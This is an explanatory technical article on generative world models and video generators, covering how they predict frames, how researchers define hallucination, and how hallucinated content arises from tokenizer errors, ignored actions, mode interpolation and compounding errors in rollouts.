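# Hallucination, Coverage Bias and Emergent Behaviour in Generative World Models

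## How a generative world model produces a future

A generative world model is a neural network that has learned, mostly from recorded video, how an environment changes over time and can generate footage of what might happen next. The environment may be a video game, a table with a robot arm over it, or a street. The model usually also takes an action, such as a key press or motor command, as input, so different actions from the same starting frame should lead to different futures. Video generators, which make clips from a text prompt or a picture, use many of the same techniques but often need no action as input.

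Generative world models can produce convincing footage of things that would not happen. Researchers call this hallucination, though they define it differently. The models also reflect the gaps in their training data, and they sometimes do things nobody trained them to do, which is called emergent behaviour. Knowing how a model predicts a single frame helps explain all three.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "world model" to an early proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who paired a controller with a second module that predicts the next input from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber later showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by such a network.

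Dreamer 4 is a good modern example of a generative world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it at Google DeepMind on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The data included video at 20 frames per second and a log of every mouse movement and key press. Of the model's 2 billion parameters, 400 million are in the part that compresses frames and 1.6 billion are in the part that predicts. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a smaller model of much the same design, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated control tasks. *CausalDreamer* (2026) builds on their model.

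### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a player stands in front of a tree in Minecraft and holds down the mouse button to chop it. The model has the last few seconds of frames and must produce the next one.

The encoder first compresses each frame into a shorter list of numbers, called the frame's *latent*. In Hansen and Wang's version, a frame has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and its latent has 4,096, all between −1 and 1. The decoder turns latents back into pictures, and the two networks together make up the *tokenizer*. Developers train the tokenizer before the rest of the system. They blank out a random share of each picture, up to nine tenths, and adjust both networks until the decoder can restore what is missing. They then freeze the tokenizer, and the rest of the system has access to the picture only through its latents.

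Next comes the dynamics model, a transformer (the architecture behind language models). It takes the latents of the recent frames, interleaved with the actions, and outputs the latent of the next frame. In symbols,

$$z_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_{t-L+1}, a_{t-L+1}, \ldots, z_t, a_t)$$

where $z$ is a latent, $a$ an action, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the number of frames that fit into its context. The sign $\sim$ means that the next latent is a random draw from a distribution. In Dreamer 4's Minecraft version $L$ is 192, or 9.6 seconds of play. This is the step at which the trunk should start to crack because the button is down, and at which it should stay whole if the player had let go.

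The decoder then renders the new latent as a picture for people to view, but the next prediction does not need that picture. In *Token-World* (2026), a model for robot manipulation, the decoder only renders, while the predictions and the robot's control policy both run on latents. A person who inspects the video therefore sees a rendering of the latents that the robot acts on, not the latents themselves.

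Hansen and Wang stress that each stage is a learned function that can fail on its own. A flaw in the encoder's output carries into every later stage.

### Denoising and random seeds

The past seldom fully determines the next frame. A pig in the meadow may turn left or right. If the dynamics model had to predict a single frame and were penalized for squared error, its best prediction would be the average of the two outcomes, a blurred pig facing in no clear direction.

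Diffusion and flow matching, two closely related methods, avoid the smear by training the network to remove noise. Take the true next latent $x_1$ and a vector $x_0$ of pure random noise, and mix them:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

with $\tau$ anywhere from 0 (only noise) to 1 (clean). The network receives the mixture together with the past frames and the action, and has to work out the clean latent. After enough examples at every level of noise, it can do this for any $\tau$.

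To generate something new, the procedure starts from fresh noise at $\tau = 0$, lets the network estimate the clean latent, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats. With $K$ steps, each one is

$$x_{\tau+1/K} = x_\tau + \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\hat{x}_1 - x_\tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $\hat{x}_1$ is the current estimate. The first estimate sits near the average of everything that could follow, since pure noise carries no information about the answer. But the noise happens to lie a little closer to one outcome than to the others, and the later steps enlarge that lean until there is one pig, facing one way.

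Typical diffusion models need 64 or more steps for a good result. Hafner and colleagues started from a baseline that, with 64 steps, generated 0.8 frames per second on one graphics processor, while the game runs at 20 frames per second. They therefore train the network to take large steps that each give the same result as two smaller ones, which reduces the number of steps to four per frame.

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which is initialised with a number called the *seed*. The same frames, action and seed produce the same future. If only the seed changes, the pig may turn the other way. Ideally, the futures from many seeds would occur in the same proportions as the real outcomes. But futures also vary when the model has learned too little about a situation, and a reader can't tell from a single sample whether it reflects real uncertainty or this gap in learning.

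Some world models don't use denoising. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues, 2026) compares denoising models with *categorical* ones, which divide a frame into patches and select each patch from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model selects words. A categorical model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. It can then sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely entry (greedy decoding), which removes the randomness.

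### Rollouts

Each prediction covers a twentieth of a second. To look further ahead, the model appends the latent it just produced to the history, takes in the next action and predicts again. This loop is called an autoregressive *rollout*. Ten seconds of Minecraft take 200 predictions, each with four denoising steps.

The history comes from real recordings in training, but during a rollout it consists more and more of the model's own output. After 9.6 seconds, Dreamer 4's context no longer contains any real frames. Small flaws in the output can build on one another, so Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past latents during generation to make the model less sensitive to such flaws. The context is also the model's only memory, and Hafner and colleagues name short memory and imprecise inventory contents as main reasons the model is still far from a full clone of the game.

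Some models generate several frames at once instead of one by one. The model in *OnlineWM* (2026) generates sixteen video frames at a time and takes actions and a text prompt as input.

### Kinds of model and their uses

Dreamer 4 is an *action-conditioned* world model, the kind people use to make decisions, for example by planning. Hansen and Wang's planner simulates many 32-step action sequences inside the model, narrows the search towards those with the highest predicted reward, and replans after every 16 steps in the environment.

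Rollouts are also used for policy training. A *policy* is the rule that picks an agent's next action, and it can practise by trial and error in rollouts instead of in the real environment. Dreamer 4's policy learned this way, without interacting with the game. When Hafner and colleagues ran it in real Minecraft for 1,000 one-hour episodes, it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of them. No previous agent had done this after learning from recordings alone. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds policy evaluation, in which engineers test a robot policy in generated video because real test stations cost so much in hardware and labour.

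Some interactive models are mainly for people to explore. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, released as a research preview in late October 2026, turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that users can move through and alter in real time. A scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 4's predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*.

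Text-to-video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo turn a prompt into a finished clip. Their main market is content creation and video editing, though robotics groups also use video models to generate demonstrations for a robot to imitate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, point out that these generators are far from the classic idea of a world model. They learn by passive observation, with no agent taking actions. Some process all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. The prompt also makes it hard to tell why something happens in a clip. An apple may fall because the model has captured something about gravity, or because the text mentioned a falling apple.

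Other models predict only in latent space. DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered chess and Go, predicts only the quantities its planner needs. V-JEPA 2, which Meta applies to robot planning, predicts an abstract representation of the coming video and leaves out the pixel detail. Dreamer 4 also predicts latents, but it has a decoder that can turn each one into an image. A model without a decoder can still predict wrongly, but it produces no video that could make the error look convincing.

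### Inside and outside the training data

Parisot and colleagues built a small Pac-Man game that shows how a model relates to its data. The board has 8 by 8 cells and one fixed wall layout, three ghosts move at random, and the actions in the training recordings are also random. The *training distribution* is the set of situations this set-up produces, together with how often each occurs. Its *support* is the set of situations whose probability is more than negligible. Three ghosts scattered over the board are common, while three packed into one corner are rare but still within the support. A board with different walls never comes up, so it lies outside the support and is *out-of-distribution* for a model trained on these recordings. The same board might be ordinary for a model trained on thousands of layouts.

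Hansen and Wang measured how accurately a tokenizer reconstructs pictures from tasks inside and outside its training set. They used PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures in decibels how closely a picture matches the true one, pixel by pixel. Higher is closer, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. The reconstructions scored 38.29 dB on tasks from the training set and 17.34 dB on tasks outside it, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 1% of the brightness range to about 14%. Wan 2.1, a general-purpose tokenizer trained on far more data, scored 36.62 dB on the same unfamiliar pictures, so they were not inherently harder to reconstruct. The tokenizer produced these errors without any prediction from the dynamics model.

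AUROC, another common score, measures how well a detector works rather than how good a picture is. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case, such as a hallucinated clip, a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Why a low average error does not vouch for a rollout

PSNR averages error over all pixels, so it can hide errors in the few that may matter most. Suppose a generated 224 by 224 pixel frame of Pong is perfect except that the ball is missing. If the ball covers 16 pixels and each is wrong by the full brightness range, the frame still scores about 35 dB, not far below what Hansen and Wang's tokenizer gets on familiar tasks. When little moves, even a forecast that keeps repeating the last frame can score well, so Hansen and Wang report a rollout's PSNR as a gain over that forecast.

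Averages over single steps also understate how often a full rollout contains an error. If 99% of steps are right and errors are independent, only about 53% of 64-step rollouts are right at every step.

Pac-Man allows a direct check of this, because its rules are known and a program can test whether every move is legal. All four designs that Parisot and colleagues trained predicted Pac-Man and the board almost perfectly in the next frame. Over 64 steps, rollouts still broke the rules, mostly through errors with the randomly moving ghosts, which the denoising models handled worse than the categorical models did. The best model, a categorical one with greedy decoding, kept about 86% of its rollouts legal to the end after a fifth of the training budget. Another categorical model, with random sampling and five ghosts on the board, kept about half legal. These are tiny networks in a toy game, so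 the percentages are weak evidence about Dreamer 4, but a larger model's next-frame score also doesn't show whether its long rollouts stay valid.

Following the game's rules also doesn't make a predicted future accurate. A ghost that goes left where the recorded ghost went right has broken no rule, but a frame-by-frame comparison with the recording would count it as an error. Greedy decoding, which did best on legality, produces the same future every time, even though the real ghosts move at random. Parisot and colleagues also measured how far each model's probabilities for the ghosts' next positions were from the true probabilities, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). With a limited number of samples, even a flawless model would score above 0. One categorical model scored 0.67, while both denoising models scored about half that, despite breaking the rules more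 often. Calling a rollout false therefore requires specifying whether it is being compared with the recorded outcome, the rules or the true probabilities. All three are available for Pac-Man, but for footage of a real street there is at most one recorded outcome.

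## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers who study hallucination in generated images and video mostly agree on the obvious examples, such as a hand with six fingers or a cup that jumps into a robot's gripper. They disagree on why these count as hallucinations, which affects how they classify harder cases. Five definitions are in use. Depending on the definition, an output is a hallucination if it doesn't fit the real data, the states an action can lead to, the true dynamics, the user's request, or a reference world that the tester specifies.

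### Outside the support of the data

For Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, a hallucination is a generated sample that the real data would never contain. Let $q(x)$ be the probability density of the real data at an image $x$. The set of hallucinations is then

$$H_\varepsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) < \varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. All other images make up the *ε-support*. Aithal and colleagues tried this on small black-and-white pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape is present with probability one half. An empty picture is legitimate, since one real picture in eight is empty. A picture with two triangles is a hallucination, and their diffusion model produced some of these.

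Whether a picture counts as a hallucination depends on the dataset. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, built a similar set in which every picture has one to three copies of a single shape. Here two triangles are normal and a triangle beside a square is a hallucination, while in the earlier set the reverse was true.

Aithal and colleagues also alternate between the training distribution and the real data distribution as the reference. For the shapes the two are the same, because one program defines both. For Minecraft they differ, because the game allows buildings that no recorded player built. If the recordings are the reference, a model that correctly draws such a building is hallucinating. Triaridis and colleagues argue that some novelty is welcome. A blend of two skin tones from the training images gives a valid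 hand, while a blend of two finger positions may give a hand with the wrong number of fingers. They conclude that no strict definition is possible for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and instead use proxies such as the share of generated images that fall inside an estimated support.

This definition also leaves out the starting frame and the action. Under it, a flawless picture of a Pac-Man board is not a hallucination, even if Pac-Man was on the far side of the board one step earlier.

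### Outside the reachable set

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) defines hallucination relative to both the current state and the action. $R(z_t)$ is the set of states reachable from the current latent state $z_t$ under any action, and $R(z_t, a_t)$ is the subset reachable under the action $a_t$ that the agent took. A predicted next state $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is a hallucination if it lies outside $R(z_t, a_t)$, meaning it has negligible probability under the environment's true dynamics.

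They distinguish two types of hallucination. In an *unreachable state* (type S), no action could lead from the current state $z_t$ to the predicted state $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, so $\hat{z}_{t+1} \notin R(z_t)$. For example, the tree in front of a Minecraft player might turn into a pig. In an *incorrect action outcome* (type A), some action could lead to the predicted state, but not the action $a_t$ that the agent took, so $\hat{z}_{t+1} \in R(z_t) \setminus R(z_t, a_t)$. For example, the tree's trunk might start to crack although the player has let go of the mouse button.

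This definition does not depend on the size of the prediction error. In a stochastic environment, $R(z_t, a_t)$ contains several states, so a prediction can be far from the recorded outcome and still be valid. In a deterministic environment, it contains only one state, so even a tiny error technically puts a prediction outside the set. Alrasheed and colleagues studied two deterministic navigation tasks, so they needed an error threshold, and they labelled predictions with above-median error as incorrect. This gives a balanced set for testing a detector, but half the predictions are labelled incorrect however good the model is.

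Each state in a rollout has to be one that the environment could reach in that number of steps under the same actions. Checking each frame separately is too lenient when the environment has random events. A Pac-Man ghost could be in the left corner after 20 steps, or in the right corner after 21, but it can't cross the board in one step. Checking each transition catches the jump. The probability threshold also has to apply to single steps, because a long sequence of ordinary events can be very improbable. Any particular sequence of 64 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 18 quintillion, although each outcome in it has a probability of 1/2.

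Checking only the last frame misses even more hallucinations. *V-ReasonBench* (2025), a test suite for reasoning in video generators, includes a clip of Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls that pass momentum along. The correct balls were moving in the last frame, but earlier frames violated conservation of momentum. The benchmark calls this *temporal hallucination*.

### Fluent but decoupled from the true dynamics

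Hansen and Wang also require a hallucination to be fluent and visually plausible but disconnected from reality. By this definition, a frame that dissolves into noise is a failure but not a hallucination. They distinguish *scene-diverging* hallucination, one of their three types, from the small errors that every long rollout accumulates. Their example is a ball in Pong that teleports back into play when a player scores, rather than one that is a few pixels out of place. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because they describe hallucination in general as rollouts that drift away from the true dynamics.

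The word "plausible" causes some confusion here because Hansen and Wang use it for how the footage looks, while Mei and colleagues use it for the events shown. In their survey of robotic video models, Mei and colleagues describe hallucinated frames as *implausible* because they are inconsistent over time or conflict with physical reality. A video of a ball teleporting can look sharp and still be implausible in this second sense.

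Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, drop the condition about appearance. They train robot policies inside a world model and needed a graded score instead of a yes or no. They compare each generated chunk of eight frames with the observed frames, using measures of visual features, depth and motion, and add a fourth measure for image quality. After rescaling each to a value $q_m$ between 0 and 1, they define the level of hallucination as

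$$h = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} q_m$$

A chunk with perfect features, depth and motion but the worst possible image quality would therefore score 0.25. Chen and colleagues call this target a proxy and not a guarantee of physical validity.

### Against the request or against physical law

A text-to-video generator often receives no starting frame or action, so it has no particular environment to match. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) count a video as hallucinated if it departs from what the user intended or disobeys physical laws. When they asked a generator for Jeff Einstein walking on a beach, it produced Albert Einstein, which counts as a hallucination even if nothing in the clip is physically wrong. *ViBe* (2024) and *Sora Detector* (2024), two projects on detecting such failures, also classify both prompt mismatches and impossible events as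 hallucinations.

If the user supplies a picture, it can serve as the reference. *HALLELUAI* (Sakpal, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes from the travel company Expedia, where a video that adds a balcony to a hotel room could mislead customers and create legal risk. The paper treats the source image as ground truth and calls any object or scene element absent from it a *new-structure hallucination*. The definition makes sense for advertising, but taken literally it also covers whatever comes into view when the camera pans past the edge of the picture.

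Researchers who study text summaries have names for this difference, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one adds something that can't be confirmed from the source, though it may be true. The hallucination tests in *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for the trustworthiness of video models, target the intrinsic kind, whereas Sakpal and colleagues count both.

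### False in a specified reference world

Liu and colleagues argue that definitions of hallucination all share one structure but differ in the source used to judge what is true. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a language model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A researcher on summarization would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on factual questions would not, because it is true in the real world.

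To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues require the tester to specify three things. The *reference world* $W$ consists of the possible states, the possible histories of interaction and the rules that connect them. The *view function* determines which part of that world the model has access to. The *conflict policy* $P$ determines which source wins when two disagree. A function $T_{W,P}$ then marks each claim $c$ in an output $y$ as true, false or unknown for the given input $x$. The output is a hallucination if

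$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

where $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a benchmark for language models, with grid worlds, chess positions and Linux terminals as reference worlds. In the grid worlds and chess, a program holds the complete state and computes the right answers, so no person has to label them. Some of the grid worlds contain signposts that contradict what the agent can see, and the conflict policy is to treat the agent's own observations as correct.

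Splitting output into claims is harder for video than for text, because a single frame shows far more than a sentence states. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even splitting a text into claims is a design choice. With video, a tester also has to decide whether details such as the pattern on the wallpaper count as claims.

### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers to the following cases. "Yes" means that the output is a hallucination.

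| Case | Outside the support | Outside the reachable set | Fluent but decoupled | Against request or physics | False in the reference world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts heads and the coin lands tails | No | No | No | No, unless the prompt asked for tails | Only if the reference includes the landing |
| The model invents a room behind a closed door | No, if the data contain such rooms | Only if the state includes the room | Unclear | No, unless the prompt describes the room | No, the claim is "unknown" |
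| An elephant flies because the prompt asks for it | Depends on the data | Yes, by real-world dynamics | Yes, by real-world dynamics | Yes, but so is an elephant that stays on the ground | Depends on the conflict policy |
| The prediction is blurred but correct | Yes, if all the data are sharp | Borderline | No | No | No |
| A sharp video shows a possible event that this action would not cause | No | Yes, type A | Yes | Only if the prompt states the action | Yes |

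Most definitions accept a prediction of heads because half of all real tosses come up heads. Comparing the prediction with the recorded outcome is stricter, as it was for the Pac-Man ghosts. Alrasheed and colleagues warn that their error-based labels would wrongly flag valid alternative futures if the environment involved chance. None of the definitions covers a model that predicts heads every time, which is the same fault as greedy decoding in Pac-Man.

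Whether a model can hallucinate the room behind a closed door depends on what the state includes. If a simulator already stores a particular room there, only that room is reachable. If the state contains only what the camera saw, many rooms fit. In that case, the formal definition of Liu and colleagues classes a claim about the room as unknown, not as a hallucination. *HalluWorld* is stricter in practice. Some of its questions can't be answered from the information the model has, so the right answer is "can't determine", and a definite answer counts as a hallucination. In the terminal tests, the language models GPT-5.5 and o3 each failed 23.1% of these questions, the lowest rate of any model tested. This rule doesn't work for video models, because they can't abstain from drawing something when the door opens. The room they draw then becomes part of the history, and a different room at the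 next opening would contradict it.

Under the definition that combines request and physics, no video of the flying elephant can pass, because one that shows it flying breaks physical law and one that shows it walking does not follow the prompt. A conflict policy resolves this, but the right policy depends on the use. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024) describes a model that was given a picture of a robot hand over a table and the instruction to wash hands. The model generated a video in which the camera moves away from the table to a kitchen sink. A film-maker might be happy with that video, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what this robot can do.

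A blurry prediction is still correct if it shows the right future, and Alrasheed and colleagues allow for the fact that even correct predictions from a model trained by regression look slightly unusual. But if the blur comes from averaging a future where the pig turns left with one where it turns right, the prediction shows neither future and so isn't correct.

The wrong action outcome is the hardest case to spot by eye. The cracking trunk looks normal, and only someone with the log of mouse clicks could tell that it should have stayed whole. This error is also serious for a planner, which chooses between actions by comparing their predicted outcomes.

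### Errors that are not hallucinations

An ordinary *prediction error* is any gap between the predicted and the actual outcome, even a two-pixel error in a ball's position. Some of these gaps are hallucinations, but many are small inaccuracies or valid alternatives. Chen and colleagues note that task failure alone does not imply hallucination. If a robot's action would make it drop a pair of headphones, a video in which it drops them is accurate.

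*Visual artefacts* such as noise, flicker or loss of sharpness are defects in the picture that don't necessarily misrepresent what happens. Sakpal and colleagues measure blur, contrast, brightness and noise separately from hallucination, whereas Chen and colleagues include image quality in their hallucination score. A blurry clip can therefore raise the hallucination score in one system but not the other.

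*Memorized footage* can be either hallucinated or correct, because hallucination depends on whether content fits the input, not on where it came from. Hansen and Wang describe how a model might redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. Each wall comes from the training data, so the picture could pass a test of support, but it contradicts the maze in the input. If the model instead reproduced a training clip that matched the current maze and actions, the result would be both memorized and correct.

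*Justified invention* fills in what the input leaves open. The prompt "a cat doing something" lets the generator choose the cat and the activity, so a cat licking its paws satisfies it. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar contrast this with a model trained only on cats and dogs that is asked to show a roaring lion. It might produce a large meowing cat in one run and a barking one in the next. These outputs also vary, but because the model lacks knowledge rather than because the prompt is open.

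### What a tester can check

All five definitions require something to compare the output with, but some references come with the input. The prompt or source image is always available, so a person or program can check any clip against it without a recording. Checking a clip against physical law doesn't require a recording either, although the judge has to infer weights, forces and distances from the picture. A rule checker like the one for Pac-Man can likewise detect unreachable states without one. Detecting an incorrect action outcome also requires the log of actions and knowledge of what each action does.

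The other references are harder to obtain. Only synthetic datasets supply the exact support. Alrasheed and colleagues state that their reachable set is not directly observable, so they used prediction error instead. Hansen and Wang can compare rollouts with the true dynamics because their benchmark includes working simulators.

From here on, *hallucination* means plausible-looking output that the real environment would not produce from the given start and action, or that contradicts the user's request. If the two conflict, the environment takes priority for an action-conditioned model and the request takes priority for an open video generator. The flying elephant is therefore not a hallucination in a film clip, but the trip to the kitchen sink is one in a robot's plan. The coin landing heads is allowed, and so is the invented room if it contradicts nothing in the input or earlier frames.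 The crack in the trunk is a hallucination, while the blurred frame is a quality defect. Published measurements rarely match this definition exactly, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reference and threshold used to calculate it.

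## How hallucinated content arises

A hallucinated frame can originate in the tokenizer, the dynamics model, or the loop that feeds each prediction back as input. Hansen and Wang name a type of hallucination for each and attribute all three to gaps in the training data. The repair depends on where the error starts, because a better dynamics model can't correct a scene that the tokenizer has already encoded incorrectly.

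### The wrong scene

In Hansen and Wang's maze example, the model redraws an unfamiliar maze with walls from its training data, which is a case of *perceptual hallucination*. The encoder learned to compress a limited number of layouts, so it represents those well and others badly. It gives a frame with a new layout the latent of the closest familiar scene, and the decoder draws that scene's walls.

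All this happens before the dynamics model has predicted anything. The model then continues from the familiar maze as if it were the real one. If a planner tries a left turn, the rollout may show the agent moving smoothly down a corridor that doesn't exist. A rule checker that examines only the rollout would find no fault, because the agent never passes through a wall shown there. Comparing the decoded first frame with the real one reveals the error.

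On ten tasks that the model had never seen, its rollouts scored 12.44 dB below a forecast that repeats the last frame. Retraining only the dynamics model on recordings of random actions in those tasks reduced the gap to 11.29 dB, while retraining the tokenizer as well put the rollouts 2.66 dB above the forecast. Most of the deficit therefore came from the tokenizer. However, this comparison penalises any model with a poor tokenizer, because the repeated frame is a real image, while the decoder produces every rollout frame.

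### The ignored action

The dynamics model can have the right scene and still ignore the controls. In most recordings of a Minecraft player standing right in front of a tree, the player is chopping it. A network can therefore predict the cracking trunk from the earlier frames alone. Write $h_t$ for the history of frames and past actions. A model that ignores the current action predicts an average over the actions people usually take in that situation:

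$$p(z_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_a p(a \mid h_t)\, p(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a)$$

If nearly everyone holds the button down at this point, the average is almost the same as the correct prediction for holding it down, so training does little to make the network use the action. The fault appears when a user lets go of the button and the trunk cracks anyway. Hansen and Wang call this *action-marginalized hallucination* and say that such a model behaves more like a video generator than a controllable world model.

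Hansen and Wang's action-shuffle test measures how much a model's prediction depends on the action. The model predicts one step from a real recorded history, and the tester measures its denoising error. The tester then shuffles the actions at random among the recordings in the batch and measures the error again. The score is the second error divided by the first. A score of 1 means that shuffling the actions doesn't raise the error, so the model isn't using them. They treat actions as ignored when the score is below 1.1, meaning that shuffling raises the error by less than 10%.

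The pretrained model had a ratio of 1.59 on ten tasks from its training set and 1.12 on the ten unseen tasks. The result for unseen tasks was just above the threshold overall, but it was below the threshold on recordings of expert policies (1.08) and above it on recordings of people playing (1.16). The threshold is a convention, and a low ratio doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the model. For example, moving the paddle can't change the path of a ball in mid-flight, and if most recordings in a batch contain the same action, shuffling changes very little. A high ratio shows that the prediction changes with the action, but the change could still be wrong.

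### Between two real outcomes

Even with the right scene and action, the model must still produce a single future by denoising. Sometimes the sample instead falls between two real outcomes, such as a pig turning left and a pig turning right. Aithal and colleagues named this *mode interpolation* in 2024, where a mode is a cluster in the data.

Aithal and colleagues demonstrated this on single numbers instead of pictures. The data came from three equally likely Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between two neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from both, so real data practically never fall there. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers, generated 100 million samples, and counted a sample as hallucinated if it lay more than about six standard deviations from every centre. A perfect generator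 would have less than an even chance of producing one such number in 100 million samples. The trained model produced enough of them to form a visible bridge between neighbouring clusters, with fewer samples towards the middle of each gap.

The explanation lies in the *score function*, the gradient of the log density:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

It points from any value $x$ towards more probable values, and a diffusion model learns it implicitly when it learns to remove noise. Between the clusters at 1 and 2, the exact score is

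$$s(x) = \frac{m(x) - x}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 1.5)/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $m(x)$ is the best estimate of which centre the sample belongs to. Just left of 1.5 the estimate is 1, and just right of it the estimate is 2. Almost the whole switch, from 1.1 to 1.9, takes place while $x$ moves by 0.011. Neural networks are poor at learning such sudden jumps, and the trained network learned a gentle ramp instead. On the ramp, a sample near 1.5 gets an estimate near 1.5, so nothing moves it towards either cluster.

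Aithal and colleagues found this smoothing mainly in the last 20 or so of the model's 1,000 denoising steps. When they ran the same denoising procedure with the exact score instead of the learned one, no samples appeared in the gaps. This control is the paper's best evidence because it isolates the learned score as the cause.

Training on more numbers and using more denoising steps both reduced the share of samples in the gaps. The distance between clusters also mattered. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, samples appeared between direct neighbours but not along the diagonals. The step count could matter for interactive world models, since Dreamer 4 uses four steps per frame. But Dreamer 4's network is trained specifically for large steps, unlike the network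 in this experiment.

With pictures, the blending happens inside the network rather than pixel by pixel, so the generated picture is sharp. In the experiment with triangles, squares and pentagons, about 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice. Aithal and colleagues mapped the network's internal representations of these images and found that images with two squares, one high and one low, lay between those with one high square and those with one low square. A blend of two pigs could likewise come out as a sharp picture of an impossible pig.

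Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 clean photographs of hands against a white background. Of the generated hands they labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had more or fewer. This weakens the common explanation that hands come out wrong because objects hide them in training photographs. It doesn't establish that interpolation is the cause, because the decisive control requires the exact score, which nobody knows for hands. They call the interpolation explanation a potential hypothesis.

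*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) confirms the link between a smooth score and hallucination, and proposes reducing hallucination by adjusting the score's smoothness during sampling. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) shows that the sampling procedure also matters. In a mixture of well-separated Gaussians, a sample first moves quickly onto the line between two centres and then travels along it. DDIM, which adds no fresh noise after the start, can get stuck near the midpoint. DDPM, which Aithal and colleagues used, adds a little noise at every step, and this can push the sample towards a real cluster. Dreamer 4's denoising loop also adds no fresh noise, so it may share DDIM's weakness, although the theory covers Gaussian mixtures, not video.

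*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) departs further from the 2024 account, mode interpolation, which it calls the "initial hypothesis". It describes hallucinations as unstable points on the surface formed by the images the model can generate. Unlike mode interpolation, this account doesn't require each hallucination to lie between two identifiable clusters.

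Smoothing also has a benefit. Chen (2025) studies it as a source of creativity in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*. If a network learned the exact score of its finite training set, denoising would only reproduce training examples. A smoothed score lets samples land between those examples, and these samples are new and valid if the real data fill that space. The blended skin tones that Triaridis and colleagues accept as valid are one such case. Removing all smoothing would therefore also remove the model's ability to generalize.

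Hallucinated samples can also get into later training data. When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model only on the previous model's output, the share of pictures with repeated shapes grew exponentially with each generation. In the grid dataset, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation.

### From one false step to a false rollout

In a rollout, a false frame becomes part of the history for the next prediction. Hansen and Wang's *scene-diverging hallucination*, in which the ball in Pong teleports back into play when someone scores, arises during rollouts. Most recorded frames of Pong show a rally and few show the moment after a point, so a model may put the ball back on the court when a rollout reaches that moment. The next frames then correctly continue the rally from the false frame, even though the ball couldn't have returned to play.

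Hansen and Wang label a rollout as divergent if it scores no better than a forecast that repeats the last frame. This test doesn't check for such events directly, so a rollout could pass even if a ball covering a few pixels teleports, and could fail because the colour of a still background slowly drifts.

Longer rollouts are more likely to contain an error. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 47% of 64-step rollouts contain at least one. Over 100 steps, or five seconds of Minecraft, the share rises to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

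One main reason real steps aren't independent is that an error changes the input to later steps. The network trained on real histories, and a history containing a mistake is less like them, so another mistake becomes more likely. Suppose the chance of a false step in a 100-step rollout rose from 1% to 10% after the first one. The average number of false steps would rise from one to more than four, although the share of rollouts with at least one would still be 63%. Researchers call this growth *compounding error*.

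The second reason is that errors cluster in difficult situations, which instead lowers the share of rollouts that fail. Suppose one starting point in ten leads into a part of the game where each step has a 10% chance of being false, and the other nine lead to no errors. The average error rate per step is still 1%, but only about 10% of rollouts contain an error. Converting a per-step error rate into a rollout failure rate therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed. Some errors also fade. A smudge on a wall may disappear in the next frame because the network has learned what clean walls look like.

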